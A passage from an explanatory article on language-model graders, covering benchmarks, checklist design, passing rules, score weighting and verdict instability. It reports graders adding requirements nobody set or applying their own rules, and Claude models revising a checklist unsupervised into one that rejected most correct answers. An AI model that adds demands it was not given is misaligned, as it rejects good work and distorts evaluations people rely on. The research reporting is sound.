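The simplest method gave the model a whole rubric, with a description of each possible score, in a single call. Two other methods had software rewrite the prompt, which sometimes made the grades much worse. Of the remaining two, "criteria decomposition" scored several criteria separately, and "list of items" asked for a yes or no on one item at a time.

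The researchers tested each of the two splitting methods on two of the four tasks. The table shows how far the models' scores were from the experts' scores on average, as a fraction of the scale. Each range covers five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of which now have successors.

| Task | How the split method worked | Error with one whole rubric | Error with the split method |
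|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Criteria scored on a scale | 0.119–0.136 | 0.136–0.180 |
| Harmful requests | Criteria scored on a scale | 0.098–0.146 | 0.196–0.387 |
| Biology answers | Yes-or-no items | 0.120–0.263 | 0.136–0.155 |
| DNA-ordering records | Yes-or-no items | 0.038–0.105 | 0.076–0.131 |

Criteria decomposition did worse than the whole rubric with every model on both tasks, although the results were close for GPT-4.1 on essays (0.136 against 0.134). But this form of decomposition had little in common with the checklists in *CheckEval*.

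| | *CheckEval* | RAND's criteria decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's answer | Yes or no | A score on a scale, such as 1 to 6 for essays |
| Author of the criteria | People, with additions by GPT-4o | A model, working from the experts' rubric |
| Combination | Share of yes answers | Weighted sum |
| Alternative | A scale score for each quality | One rubric describing every score |
| Measure of success | Correlation with people's scores | Distance from experts' scores |

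RAND's version kept the scale scores that *CheckEval* was designed to eliminate, and it added weights. Software chose the weights to minimize the error on 85 model-written examples. In the published essay version, structure and coherence count for 49% of the grade, and language and mechanics for 8%. The experts had given each essay one overall score, without weights. The RAND researchers suspect that their criteria and weights fitted the model-written examples too closely. Weighting didn't reliably help in *CheckEval* either, even with weights learned from human scores.

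The alternatives to a checklist also differed. G-Eval gives the grader a scale with little guidance on what each number means, whereas RAND's essay rubric describes each of its six scores in a paragraph. A checklist can add less when the scale is already that well defined.

A grader can also do well on one of the two measures of success and badly on the other. If it scores every essay exactly one point too low, its scores correlate perfectly with the experts' scores but have a large error. *CheckEval* doesn't show that its scores would be close to an expert's, which RAND's test requires.

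RAND's list-of-items method is much closer to a checklist. Experts wrote between 1 and 22 items for each biology question. The whole-rubric method put all of them into one call, while the list-of-items method asked about each item separately and added up the yes answers. Asking separately reduced the error of the three less capable models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku's falling from 0.263 to 0.155. It slightly increased the error of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 0.120 to 0.144. With only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error. On the DNA-ordering records, asking separately increased the error for all five models.

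Dev and colleagues recommend using one whole rubric by default, and suggest testing yes-or-no items when the grader is small or the list is long. That makes sense for essays, where the standard is an expert's overall impression. GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric came closer to the experts' essay grades than three administrative assistants did, and graded 47 essays for about 19 cents. The blue-sky task is different because one false statement should be enough to fail a response, and an overall score can hide it. The RAND results are good evidence against splitting a general impression into model-written scales, but they provide much less evidence about checking facts that an evaluator has already listed.

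### How accurately models decide a single check

Both of those studies measured overall scores, in which errors on individual checks can cancel out. Two benchmarks from 2026 test the individual verdicts.

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 items, each consisting of an instruction, a model's response and one check that people had written or verified. They labeled 2,034 of the items easy and 1,452 hard, depending on whether four grader models agreed when grading the check on its own. The table shows the balanced accuracy of some of the graders they tested, all now older models. Guessing would score 50%.

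| Grader | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |

The highest and lowest scores in the hard column partly reflect how the researchers built the benchmark. Models also supplied the labels, and o3 was one of the two that settled the hard items, which favors its score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four graders whose disagreement made an item hard. On every hard item, at least one of those four was wrong, which lowers their scores. In a sample of 160 items from both groups, people agreed with the labels 85% of the time, so differences among the top few graders may not mean much.

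Even so, every model tested on both the easy and the hard items scored much lower on the hard ones. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a grader, was barely better than guessing on the hard items.

Most of the four graders that Pan and colleagues examined in detail had trouble checking whether a response stays on topic, follows a required format, meets a general standard of quality, completes a task, or keeps up an assigned persona. Most of these checks lack a clear dividing line between yes and no. Format does have one, and the researchers suggest checking it with a program instead. The order of items in a response is also often easy to verify with code, but GPT-4o was right on only 61% of checks about it.

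RuVerBench has fewer items but more reliable labels. Two groups of people independently judged all 2,458 checks and agreed on 90.4% of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81). The researchers then re-examined every disagreement. The work took about 500 hours. 1,615 of the checks concern research reports, and 843 concern trajectories, which are the full records of a coding agent's messages, actions and results. The reports average 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the trajectories average 49,400.

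| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 88.1 | 71.6 |

These figures are balanced accuracies, and each column averages four categories of check. The best models, which now have newer versions, were about as accurate as people. The human figure is the average of the two groups. On coding, the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the researchers' internal group scored only 86.2. The comparison also slightly favors people, because wherever the two groups agreed, their answer was counted as correct and neither could lose points.

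The small model did well on reports and poorly on trajectories. A small grader may be good enough when the evidence is in a few pages of text, but following what an agent did over dozens of steps is much harder. Peng and colleagues deliberately left out ambiguous checks, so graders will probably do worse on checklists that include them.

### Partial evidence and added demands

Peng and colleagues read through the grading mistakes of leading models and found two main types. The models accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, or they added demands that weren't part of it.

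One check required a table row about a particular study to include the study's title, a statistic called an F-test, and industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B answered yes for a row that covered the right study but gave its market, period and main conclusion instead. Another check required all the information in a report to date from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview accepted the period stated in the report and missed older evidence further down.

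Graders make the opposite mistake, rejecting a good answer, when they add demands to a check. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described filters for copied computer code because it never called them a necessary safeguard, although the people who labeled the answer considered the description sufficient. On the blue-sky task, a grader would make the same kind of error if it rejected the short rival answer on check 3 for not explaining why short waves scatter more. The check requires only the reason, and the answer gives it.

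Sometimes a grader applies its own rule instead of the check it was given. One check required a coding agent to address the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and the grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, approved because the user had written in English too. Replying in the user's language is usually sensible, but here it failed the check.

The same model can be strict on one kind of work and lenient on another, so an evaluator can't rely on its general reputation for strictness. GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps in coding tasks as required, yet it tended to accept research reports that only nearly met a requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 was more lenient on code and stricter on reports.

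Better wording of the check can prevent some of these errors. If a requirement applies only in certain cases, the check should include the answer to give in all the others. For example, a check might read, "If the response compares light to something else, is the comparison accurate? Answer yes if it makes no comparison."

### Strict and flexible prompts

An evaluator can also try to correct the grader with a general instruction. Peng and colleagues tested two additions to their standard prompt on six models. They instructed the grader either to answer yes only if the response met the requirement explicitly and completely (the strict version) or to accept different wording with the same meaning (the flexible version).

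On research reports, neither addition changed any model's score by more than 4 points. The additions may have made little difference because the standard prompt for reports already included instructions to accept paraphrases and reject partial coverage.

The effects on coding trajectories were larger and less predictable. The strict prompt raised balanced accuracy by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. The flexible prompt hurt five of the six models, by up to 8.1 points. These figures come from a fifth of the benchmark, about 170 coding checks. If that sample had the same mix as the whole, the correct verdict was "no" for only about 30 of them, so changing a few verdicts could move balanced accuracy by several points. The results suggest that a stricter prompt may help some graders and harm others.

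It is usually better to settle the question in the check itself. The short rival answer says that blue light "reaches you from the whole sky" but never says outright that the air scatters light in all directions, so a strict grader might fail it on check 2 and a flexible one might pass it. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a sentence to the check: "Saying that the light reaches us from all over the sky is enough."

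The rules that Peng and colleagues gave their human annotators address both types of error, and most of them work equally well as instructions to a model. A prompt for a single check could read:

> You will see a task, a response and one requirement. Decide only whether the response meets the requirement. Apply the requirement as written, without adding conditions. Accept different wording with the same meaning, but answer NO if any required part is missing or wrong. Required numbers, formats and terms must match exactly. Read the whole response, since the evidence may be in several places. Do not treat a statement that the response will do something as evidence that it did. First quote the passage that decides the question, or write "none". Then explain your decision in one sentence and answer YES or NO. If the requirement is too unclear to decide, add the word REVIEW.

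For check 3 on the faulty blue-sky response, the grader has to quote the sentence about "the longest waves". Copying it out should make the reversal harder to overlook. The prompt has the grader write its explanation before its verdict because that order improved accuracy in *RUBRICEVAL*.

### One check or several per call

Pan and colleagues also compared showing a grader one check at a time with showing it the whole list. They tested two models in each setup, with and without an explanation before the verdict. The figures are balanced accuracies on a mix of easy and hard items.

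| | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdict only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole list, explanation first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One at a time, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One at a time, explanation first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Asking for explanations improved accuracy by 7 to 9 points, and checking each requirement in a separate call improved it by 7 to 12. With explanations, separate calls helped mainly on the easy items, where GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 80% to 96%. On the hard items, it rose only from 59% to 63%. Separate calls seem to prevent careless mistakes more than they help with difficult judgments.

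The benchmark probably exaggerates the benefit, especially for GPT-4.1. The researchers discarded every check on which their four graders agreed when reading the whole list, so the benchmark concentrates on checks that are hard to grade that way. GPT-4.1 was one of those graders, and its one-at-a-time verdicts helped set the labels for the easy items. Qwen2.5-32B, which had no part in the labeling, still gained 11 points on easy items and 5 on hard ones.

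Checking each requirement separately also made the score depend less on the choice of grader. Three graders assessed the same model's responses on a test of following instructions. When they graded against the whole list at once, without explanations, their estimates of the model's success rate ranged from 55% to 80%. When they checked each requirement separately, with explanations, the estimates ranged from 62% to 74%.

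Putting several checks in one call reduced accuracy most on long coding trajectories. Peng and colleagues found that with four or five checks per call, every model they tested lost accuracy, often more than 10 points. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two checks per call, 23.0 with four and 35.4 with five. It had scored 80.8 on the full set of coding checks, so a loss of 35 points would leave it no better than guessing. Losses were much smaller on research reports. With four checks per call, none of the six models lost more than 1.9 points, although some lost 5 or 6 with three.

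In a pilot test on short texts, Lee, Kim and colleagues found no noticeable difference between asking questions one at a time and asking them in groups. The stronger models RAND tested graded biology answers slightly better when they were given all the items together. Grouping seems to hurt grading most when the grader has to search a long record for scattered evidence.

Those are also the cases in which separate calls use the most tokens. For ten checks on an average coding trajectory, the grader reads about 494,000 tokens in separate calls, compared with about 49,000 in a single call. Evaluators who can't use separate calls for every response can grade a sample both ways, then combine into one call only the checks whose verdicts stay the same.

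## How the checks and the passing rule set strictness

A checklist's strictness depends on what its checks require and on the passing rule that turns their results into a grade. Even one unnecessary check can fail responses that any expert would accept. A grader that seems too strict may be applying a strict checklist as written.

### One set of answers, several grades

The faulty blue-sky response fails only check 3, the reason blue light scatters more. Suppose another response gives the right reason in words a child can follow but is 104 words long, so it fails only check 1, the word limit. For the weighted rules, suppose the evaluator assigns 2 points to the word limit, 5 to scattering, 8 to the right reason and 5 to simple language, for a total of 20.

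| Passing rule | False reason (fails check 3) | Too long (fails check 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | Fail | Fail |
| At most one failure | Pass | Pass |
| Share of checks met | 75% | 75% |
| Weighted points | 12 of 20, or 60% | 18 of 20, or 90% |
| Weighted points, minus 8 for a false reason | 4 of 20, or 20% | 18 of 20, or 90% |

Only the weighted rules tell the two responses apart. The others treat a false explanation and a few extra words as equally serious.

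An evaluator can also decide which failed checks are enough on their own to fail a response. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, an attempt passes if it meets every check labeled "crux" or "critical", regardless of the other checks. *GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark, adds up weighted points but sets the score to zero if the response contains a critical error. If the evaluator made check 3 essential and check 1 optional, the false explanation would fail and the long one would pass.

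### Points and penalties in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses weighted points. It contains 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own list of checks written by physicians. According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), each check carries between −10 and +10 points, and a response collects the points of every check it meets, including the negative ones. The score is this total divided by the sum of the positive points, and a negative result counts as 0.

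In one example, a user describes a hemophilia patient who keeps bleeding despite treatment. The response recommends fluids but doesn't mention calling for emergency help and gives no dose for the clotting treatment.

| Check | Points available | Points received |
|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first two sentences | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
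| Mentions fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose | +8 | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, so the score is 0. Without the negative check, it would have been 7/25, or 0.28. The physicians who wrote this list made one omission count twice, which seems reasonable because that omission could be fatal.

Scoring by points can also favor longer answers, since they have more chances to meet a check. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a length correction introduced with HealthBench Professional, a later version of the benchmark. On the benchmark's hard questions, the correction subtracts 7.84 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. KMed-31B's answers to these questions averaged about 4,100 characters, so the correction lowered its score by roughly 16 points.

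### Why long all-must-pass lists are harsh

Suppose each check on a list of ten wrongly fails 5% of correct responses, and these errors are independent. A correct response then passes all ten checks with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599. Requiring every check to pass therefore rejects about 40% of correct responses, even though each check looks reasonable on its own.

If the rule allows one failure, the response also passes when exactly one check goes wrong. The probability of that is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.315, which raises the total probability of passing to 0.914.

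| Number of checks | Correct responses that pass: all must pass | Correct responses that pass: at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 91% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% |
| 30 | 21% | 55% |

If a response must pass all ten checks, each check can wrongly fail only about 0.5% of correct responses for 95% of them to pass overall. Taking a majority vote on each check can help if the grader's mistakes are random, but not if the check demands too much. If the checks tend to wrongly fail the same responses, fewer correct responses are rejected than the table shows.

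A strict rule that requires passing every check still makes sense when every check is necessary. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow long company handbooks while doing routine office work. Each task has 12.7 checks on average, and programs decide all of them, so no grading model adds errors. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5 (now succeeded by a newer version), passed every check in 36.2% of its attempts. Allowing one failed check roughly doubled the top agents' scores. The paper still ranks agents by the strict rule, because a business process that violates one control has failed.

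Medical advice is different because a good answer can leave a lot out. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 checks for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. The answers met an average of 10.19 of the 30 checks, so a rule requiring every check to pass would have failed almost everyone. The researchers instead gave zero to any response that meets fewer than 10 checks, with each check from the tenth onward adding 1/21 of the full score. Even this rule is demanding, because the median physician answer met 9 checks and would have scored zero.

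### How much the rule changes the results

A model can have a high average score and still fail at least one check on many tasks. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), where one agent takes over another's unfinished work, GPT-5.4 averaged 92.76 out of 100 but met every check on only 52.1% of tasks. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When a Kimi model received structured notes about the work so far, it fully completed 67 more tasks, but its average fell by 3.33 points.

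The passing rule can also change which model ranks first. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers to 123 financial questions in three ways. Both models in the table now have successors.

| Rule | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks met | 87.59% | 85.45% |
| Weighted points | 87.61% | 85.92% |
| All must pass | 69.11% | 71.54% |

Missing answers seem to explain this reversal. GPT-5.6 Sol returned no valid answer to six questions and Claude Opus 5 to one, and each counted as a failure on every check. Every question carries 100 points, so counting only the questions each model answered gives GPT-5.6 Sol 90.3% of the points and Claude Opus 5 88.3%. A missing answer loses far more points than a near miss under partial credit, but both count as the same failure when an answer must pass every check.

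Moving a cutoff usually affects pass rates more than rankings. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, 31.72% of attempts passed at a cutoff of 85% and 7.38% at 95%, but the rankings at the two cutoffs had a correlation of 0.868. Adjusting the weights of the checks may not help much. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the answers to the checks fixed and compared several ways of weighting and grouping them. None consistently improved accuracy, and the content of the checks mattered more.

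### The checks matter more than the grader

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested the effect of checklist content directly. They invented 12 cloud computing environments, each with two security weaknesses, and wrote 72 reports of the kind an inspecting agent might produce. Of these, 24 were correct, and the other 48 each had one planted flaw: a missed weakness, an invented one, a real one in the wrong place, or an exaggerated account of the danger. They gave the grader the facts about the environment, a report and a checklist, and the report had to pass every check.

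Six hand-written checks per environment passed 95.8% of the correct reports, while twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4.2%. Both lists rejected every flawed report.

Changing the grader made little difference. With Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as graders, between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports passed the hand-written list, and between 0% and 4.2% passed the model-written list. Nearly every model-written check that a correct report failed required something the task didn't, such as advice on fixing the weakness.

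The comparison gives the hand-written list an advantage, because its author knew which flaws the reports contained. Opus saw only the facts about each environment, and its instructions didn't say that advice was optional. Even when Opus's list was cut to the four most important checks, only 20.8% of correct reports passed, so length wasn't the main problem.

The choice of grader had little effect here, but it may matter more elsewhere, because all three graders came from one company and the checks mostly concerned plain facts. Graders differed much more on the harder checks in the previous section. The Claude models also differed widely when they scored reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities and a report needed a 5 on each to pass. Under that rule, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

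The researchers repeated the test with ten general checks on two public datasets that people had labeled. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, some with factual errors. RAGTruth contains answers and news summaries, some with claims that their sources don't support. The table shows the share of good responses that passed and the share of bad ones that failed.

| Grading method | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught |
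|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On RAGTruth, increasing the number of checks from three to ten rejected another 36% of the good responses and caught hardly any more bad ones. One check, which prohibited any inference beyond what the source directly supports, failed about half of the good answers to questions. Answering a question from several passages usually takes a little inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

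### Allowing one failure

For their later experiments, Asgari and colleagues expanded the set to 108 reports, 36 of them correct, and had Opus draft new checks, 4 to 10 per environment. When a report had to pass every check, 5.6% of the correct reports passed. Allowing one failed check, with the grader's answers unchanged, raised this to 69.4%. Three rounds of rewording the checks had left the figure at 5.6%.

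But allowing one failed check can make a good checklist miss most flawed reports. The paper prints the grader's answers for one environment, where the hand-written list catches five of six flawed reports. Four of those five fail only one check each, so with one failure allowed, the list would catch only one flawed report. Removing unnecessary checks is usually better than loosening the rule for all of them.

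### How plain accuracy hides a harsh checklist

Evaluators often test a grader on responses with planted flaws, so most of the test items should fail. The draft caught 98.6% of the flawed reports and passed 5.6% of the correct ones. If 90% of the test items are flawed, its accuracy is 0.9 × 98.6% + 0.1 × 5.6%, or 89%. If half are flawed, its accuracy is 52%, barely better than guessing.

The hand-written list passed 97.2% of the correct reports in the larger set and caught 83.3% of the flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 90% on the even mix but only 85% on the set that is 90% flawed, so the nearly useless draft would look better there. Reporting both rates, or balanced accuracy, avoids this mistake.

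### Dividing the blame among checks

An evaluator with labeled responses can find out which checks cause grading errors. Because several checks may fail the same response, Asgari and colleagues divide each failure equally among the checks that caused it, instead of simply counting how often each check fails a response. If three checks fail a response, each is assigned one third of that failure.

This equal division is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to share a joint result among the players who produced it. If we add the checks to an empty list in random order, the response fails as soon as one of the three failed checks is added, and each of the three is equally likely to come first. When every check must pass, the value for each failed check is therefore exactly one divided by the number of failed checks.

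A share in failing a bad response counts as credit, and a share in failing a good one counts as blame. Suppose a blue-sky list has three checks:

- A: Does the response give the right reason why blue light scatters more?
- B: Does it explain that the air scatters light in all directions?
- C: Does it mention that sunlight is a mixture of all the colors?

| Response | Should it pass? | Checks that fail it | Shares |
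|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty response about the longest waves | No | A | A: 1 credit |
| "The sky reflects the ocean" | No | A, B, C | A, B and C: 1/3 credit each |
| The short, dull, correct response | Yes | C | C: 1 blame |
| The reference answer | Yes | None | None |

Check A has 1⅓ credits and is the only check that catches the faulty response, so it has to stay. Check C has ⅓ credit and one full blame. Deleting it would let the dull response pass without letting any bad responses through.

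Check B also looks unnecessary here, but only because no response in this small set omits the scattering and gets everything else right. A check can receive low credit because the test set lacks the flaw it is meant to catch. The evaluator should also recalculate the credits after each deletion, since two checks may each be safe to delete alone but not together.

### Why a model shouldn't revise its own checklist unsupervised

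Having a model revise a checklist can make it reject far more correct answers. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models review a hand-written checklist for gaps and ambiguities and revise it over four rounds. In two runs with Opus, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% and 11.1%. It fell to 5.6% with Haiku and 63.9% with Sonnet. Most of the additions required advice on fixing the weaknesses.

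Labeled examples had the opposite effect. The researchers showed 36 reports to Opus, each marked pass or fail, together with the grader's answers, and asked it to revise its draft list once. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to about 83%, and all the flawed ones still failed. Opus's revision made advice optional and added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness.

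Further reviews without labels then undid part of this. Opus deleted the open question in nearly every environment, once calling it "the vague completeness check". The list had caught every report that omitted a weakness the list's author hadn't foreseen, but after four rounds it caught only 25% of them in one run and 8.3% in the other. Of the 186 checks the models deleted across all the reviews, 78 had been the only check to catch some flawed report, and only two had ever failed a correct one.

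The same thing happened on the public datasets, where one review of a checklist learned from human labels reduced the share of good responses that passed from 78.4% to 54.9% on SummEdits and from 71.4% to 46.4% on RAGTruth. The test reports the model wrote for itself didn't expose the problem, because it wrote them to the same mistaken standard.

Reviews that could only delete or merge checks did little or no harm. Freezing the checks that came from people or labels, and using credit and blame to screen other changes, also worked in most cases. The samples were small, but the drops are too large to be chance. Claude models did all the writing, revising and grading, so other models might drift in a different direction.

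### Testing a checklist on different attempts

Real responses can also help improve a checklist, even without labels. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has models attempt a task, then compares the attempts to find defects in the checks. Suppose the task is to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in fixed numbers, which won't update when the data change. If both get the same grade, the list lacks a check that distinguishes them. If several apparently good attempts fail the same check, that check may be unfair. A check whose verdict changes when the grader repeats it may be too vague. A check that every attempt passes may be redundant, although every attempt may also pass an essential safety check.

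On 259 spreadsheet tasks, checklists from this system passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, while lists a model wrote from a simple prompt passed 42.6%. However, when the system had only one attempt to learn from, its first draft did about as well as the finished list. The gain came from a better prompt and access to the reference solution, which the simple prompt didn't include.

Attempts from three different models exposed more defects and led to repairs on 20 tasks where a single attempt had revealed no problem. Reviewing agents examined 19 of these repairs and judged 11 helpful and four harmful. The reference solution itself was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. But some repairs made the checklist accept a mistake that all three models shared, so agreement among models can't replace human labels.

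### When the checks leave the winner open

A checklist may give a clear result on every requirement and still not show which of two responses is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Response A offers walking and the bus, and mentions the cost. Response B recommends one option in a few words. Each response meets two of the rubric's four criteria.

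| Criterion | A | B | Weights that favor A | Weights that favor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with the first set of weights, and B wins by the same margin with the second. If the rubric doesn't specify which set to use, a grader that names a winner is applying a preference that isn't in the rubric.

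To measure how often this happens, the researchers told graders which response was better on each of five criteria, so the graders didn't have to judge that themselves. The instructions allowed a winner only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If each response was better on something, the grader had to answer "underdetermined", and it was not allowed to decide by counting criteria. Six open models, most of them now outdated, handled all the clear cases correctly. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, however, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Whenever a model chose the same response in both orders, that response was better on more criteria, which matched the counting rule the instructions had prohibited.

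Models that reason before answering broke the rule in only two of 9,720 judgments. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol never broke it in 400 judgments of actual responses when given an explicit rule for conflicts. Without that rule, it named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it didn't state the preference behind its choice. Choosing isn't necessarily wrong when the instructions leave the matter open, but readers can't tell whose preference decided the result.

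An explicit rule doesn't correct how the grader assesses the individual criteria. The researchers also used pairs where four people agreed that each response was better on at least one criterion. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 judgments. It followed the rule every time but assessed the criteria differently from the people.

### What the designer should specify

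Pan, Xia and colleagues recommend stating, before grading starts, how to resolve conflicts. The designer can set exact weights, a range for each weight, an order of priority, or a veto for serious failures, and can let the grader leave a comparison undecided.

We ​ight ranges are useful when nobody can justify exact weights. Suppose four criteria must each have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. A response that wins on three criteria and loses on one always wins overall, because the three weights add up to at least 0.60 and the fourth is at most 0.40. If it wins on two, loses on one and ties on the last, the result can be a draw, so the ranges alone don't determine a winner.

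The researchers tried these ranges on 30,425 comparisons that people had judged on four criteria and overall. The ranges settled 80.5% of the comparisons, up from 78.0% for the rule that leaves every conflict open. But the verdicts on the newly settled comparisons contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the other verdicts.

For the blue-sky task, a complete passing rule could be short:

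> The word limit, the scattering and the right reason are essential. A response that misses any of them fails, and so does an empty response. Between two responses that pass, prefer the one that avoids or explains technical words. If they are equal on that, prefer the one with no sentence longer than 20 words. If they are still equal, record a tie.

A program can apply this rule to the grader's answers, so the grader never has to weigh one check against another. A teacher who cares more about short sentences than technical words can swap the two preferences and recalculate the results without regrading.

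## How often a grader changes its verdict on the same answer

A passing rule always turns the same check results into the same grade, but the grader's result for a check may change from yes to no between rounds. An evaluator can measure how often this happens by grading the same responses again, without human labels.

### Measuring the flip rate

1. Freeze everything except the grader's output. Save the responses, references, checklist, prompt and settings, and request a dated version of the grading model, since a general name may point to a newer model next month. If the tested model wrote new responses for each round, the result would mix its variation with the grader's.
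2. Draw a sample that resembles the full set. A sample of easy cases will make the grader look steadier than it is.
3. Grade each response several times, say ten. Start every round in a new conversation with no earlier verdicts in it, and turn off any cache that returns stored replies.
4. Record the answer to every check as well as the final grade, and count unreadable replies separately. In an early test by Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies contained no verdict that the software could read. Later tests forced the output into a fixed structure.
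5. Compute the flip rate of each item, which is the share of rounds that disagree with the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (rounds with the most common verdict / all rounds)

Suppose grader A from the earlier example runs check 3, the reason blue light scatters more, ten times on each of five blue-sky responses.

| Response | Yes | No | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The short, dull, correct response | 10 | 0 | 0% |
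| "The sky reflects the ocean" | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| "Blue light scatters more because it is lighter" | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The faulty response about the longest waves | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| "Blue light wiggles faster, so the air bounces it around more" | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The mean flip rate is 18%, but none of the five responses is close to that. Two get the same verdict every time, and the grader is about as likely to pass one as to fail it. The last response describes light as wiggling faster, which does mean shorter waves, but its verdict varies because the check doesn't say whether that wording counts. Adding a sentence to the check would probably help more than any number of extra rounds. The mean doesn't show this problem, so it is worth reading the items with the highest flip rates.

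Some studies instead report how often two runs disagree, which gives larger numbers. If 10% of runs return the less common verdict, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

Too few rounds can also hide instability. A response with a true flip rate of 10% has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting its usual verdict five times in a row, and a 35% chance of getting it ten times in a row.

### Why identical inputs get different verdicts

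A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every possible next token and normally picks one at random, favoring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors them. At temperature 0 the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should produce the same output.

Models that run on shared servers still vary at temperature 0, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition affects the rounding. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Servers process requests from many users in batches to save time, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the hardware may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026)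 points out that the computation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins.

These differences are tiny, but according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), they can change the chosen token when the top two scores are nearly equal. One different word early in an explanation can then lead the grader to a different conclusion.

Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this effect. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini as the grader at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and the grader's scores still varied over ten runs. Engineers can write the underlying routines so that results don't depend on the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for running models has begun to include such routines. These routines mainly help evaluators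 who run an open model themselves.

Graders that reason before giving a verdict have more chances to diverge between runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 difficult coding and math prompts at temperature 0, then reran each setup unchanged. Between 17.7% and 21.2% of the outcomes (win, tie or loss) changed on a rerun when GPT-4.1 reasoned first, compared with between 2.0% and 7.0% when it gave only a verdict.

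A lower flip rate doesn't make the short format better. With the standard criteria, the verdict-only judge called ties on 43.5% of the prompts, up from 18.5%, and some of its stability may come from calling ties instead of picking a winner. The short prompt also left out other instructions, so the missing explanation may not account for the whole difference. Explanations also made graders more accurate in the checklist tests by Pan, Lin and colleagues, and that accuracy is worth more than a lower flip rate.

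### Close answers, judged directly

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated the same comparisons far more often than most studies do. Two small OpenAI models, both now outdated, chose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks, ranging from math and coding to role-play. Each model compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, the default, and could also declare a tie. Ten further trials per pair used temperature 0.

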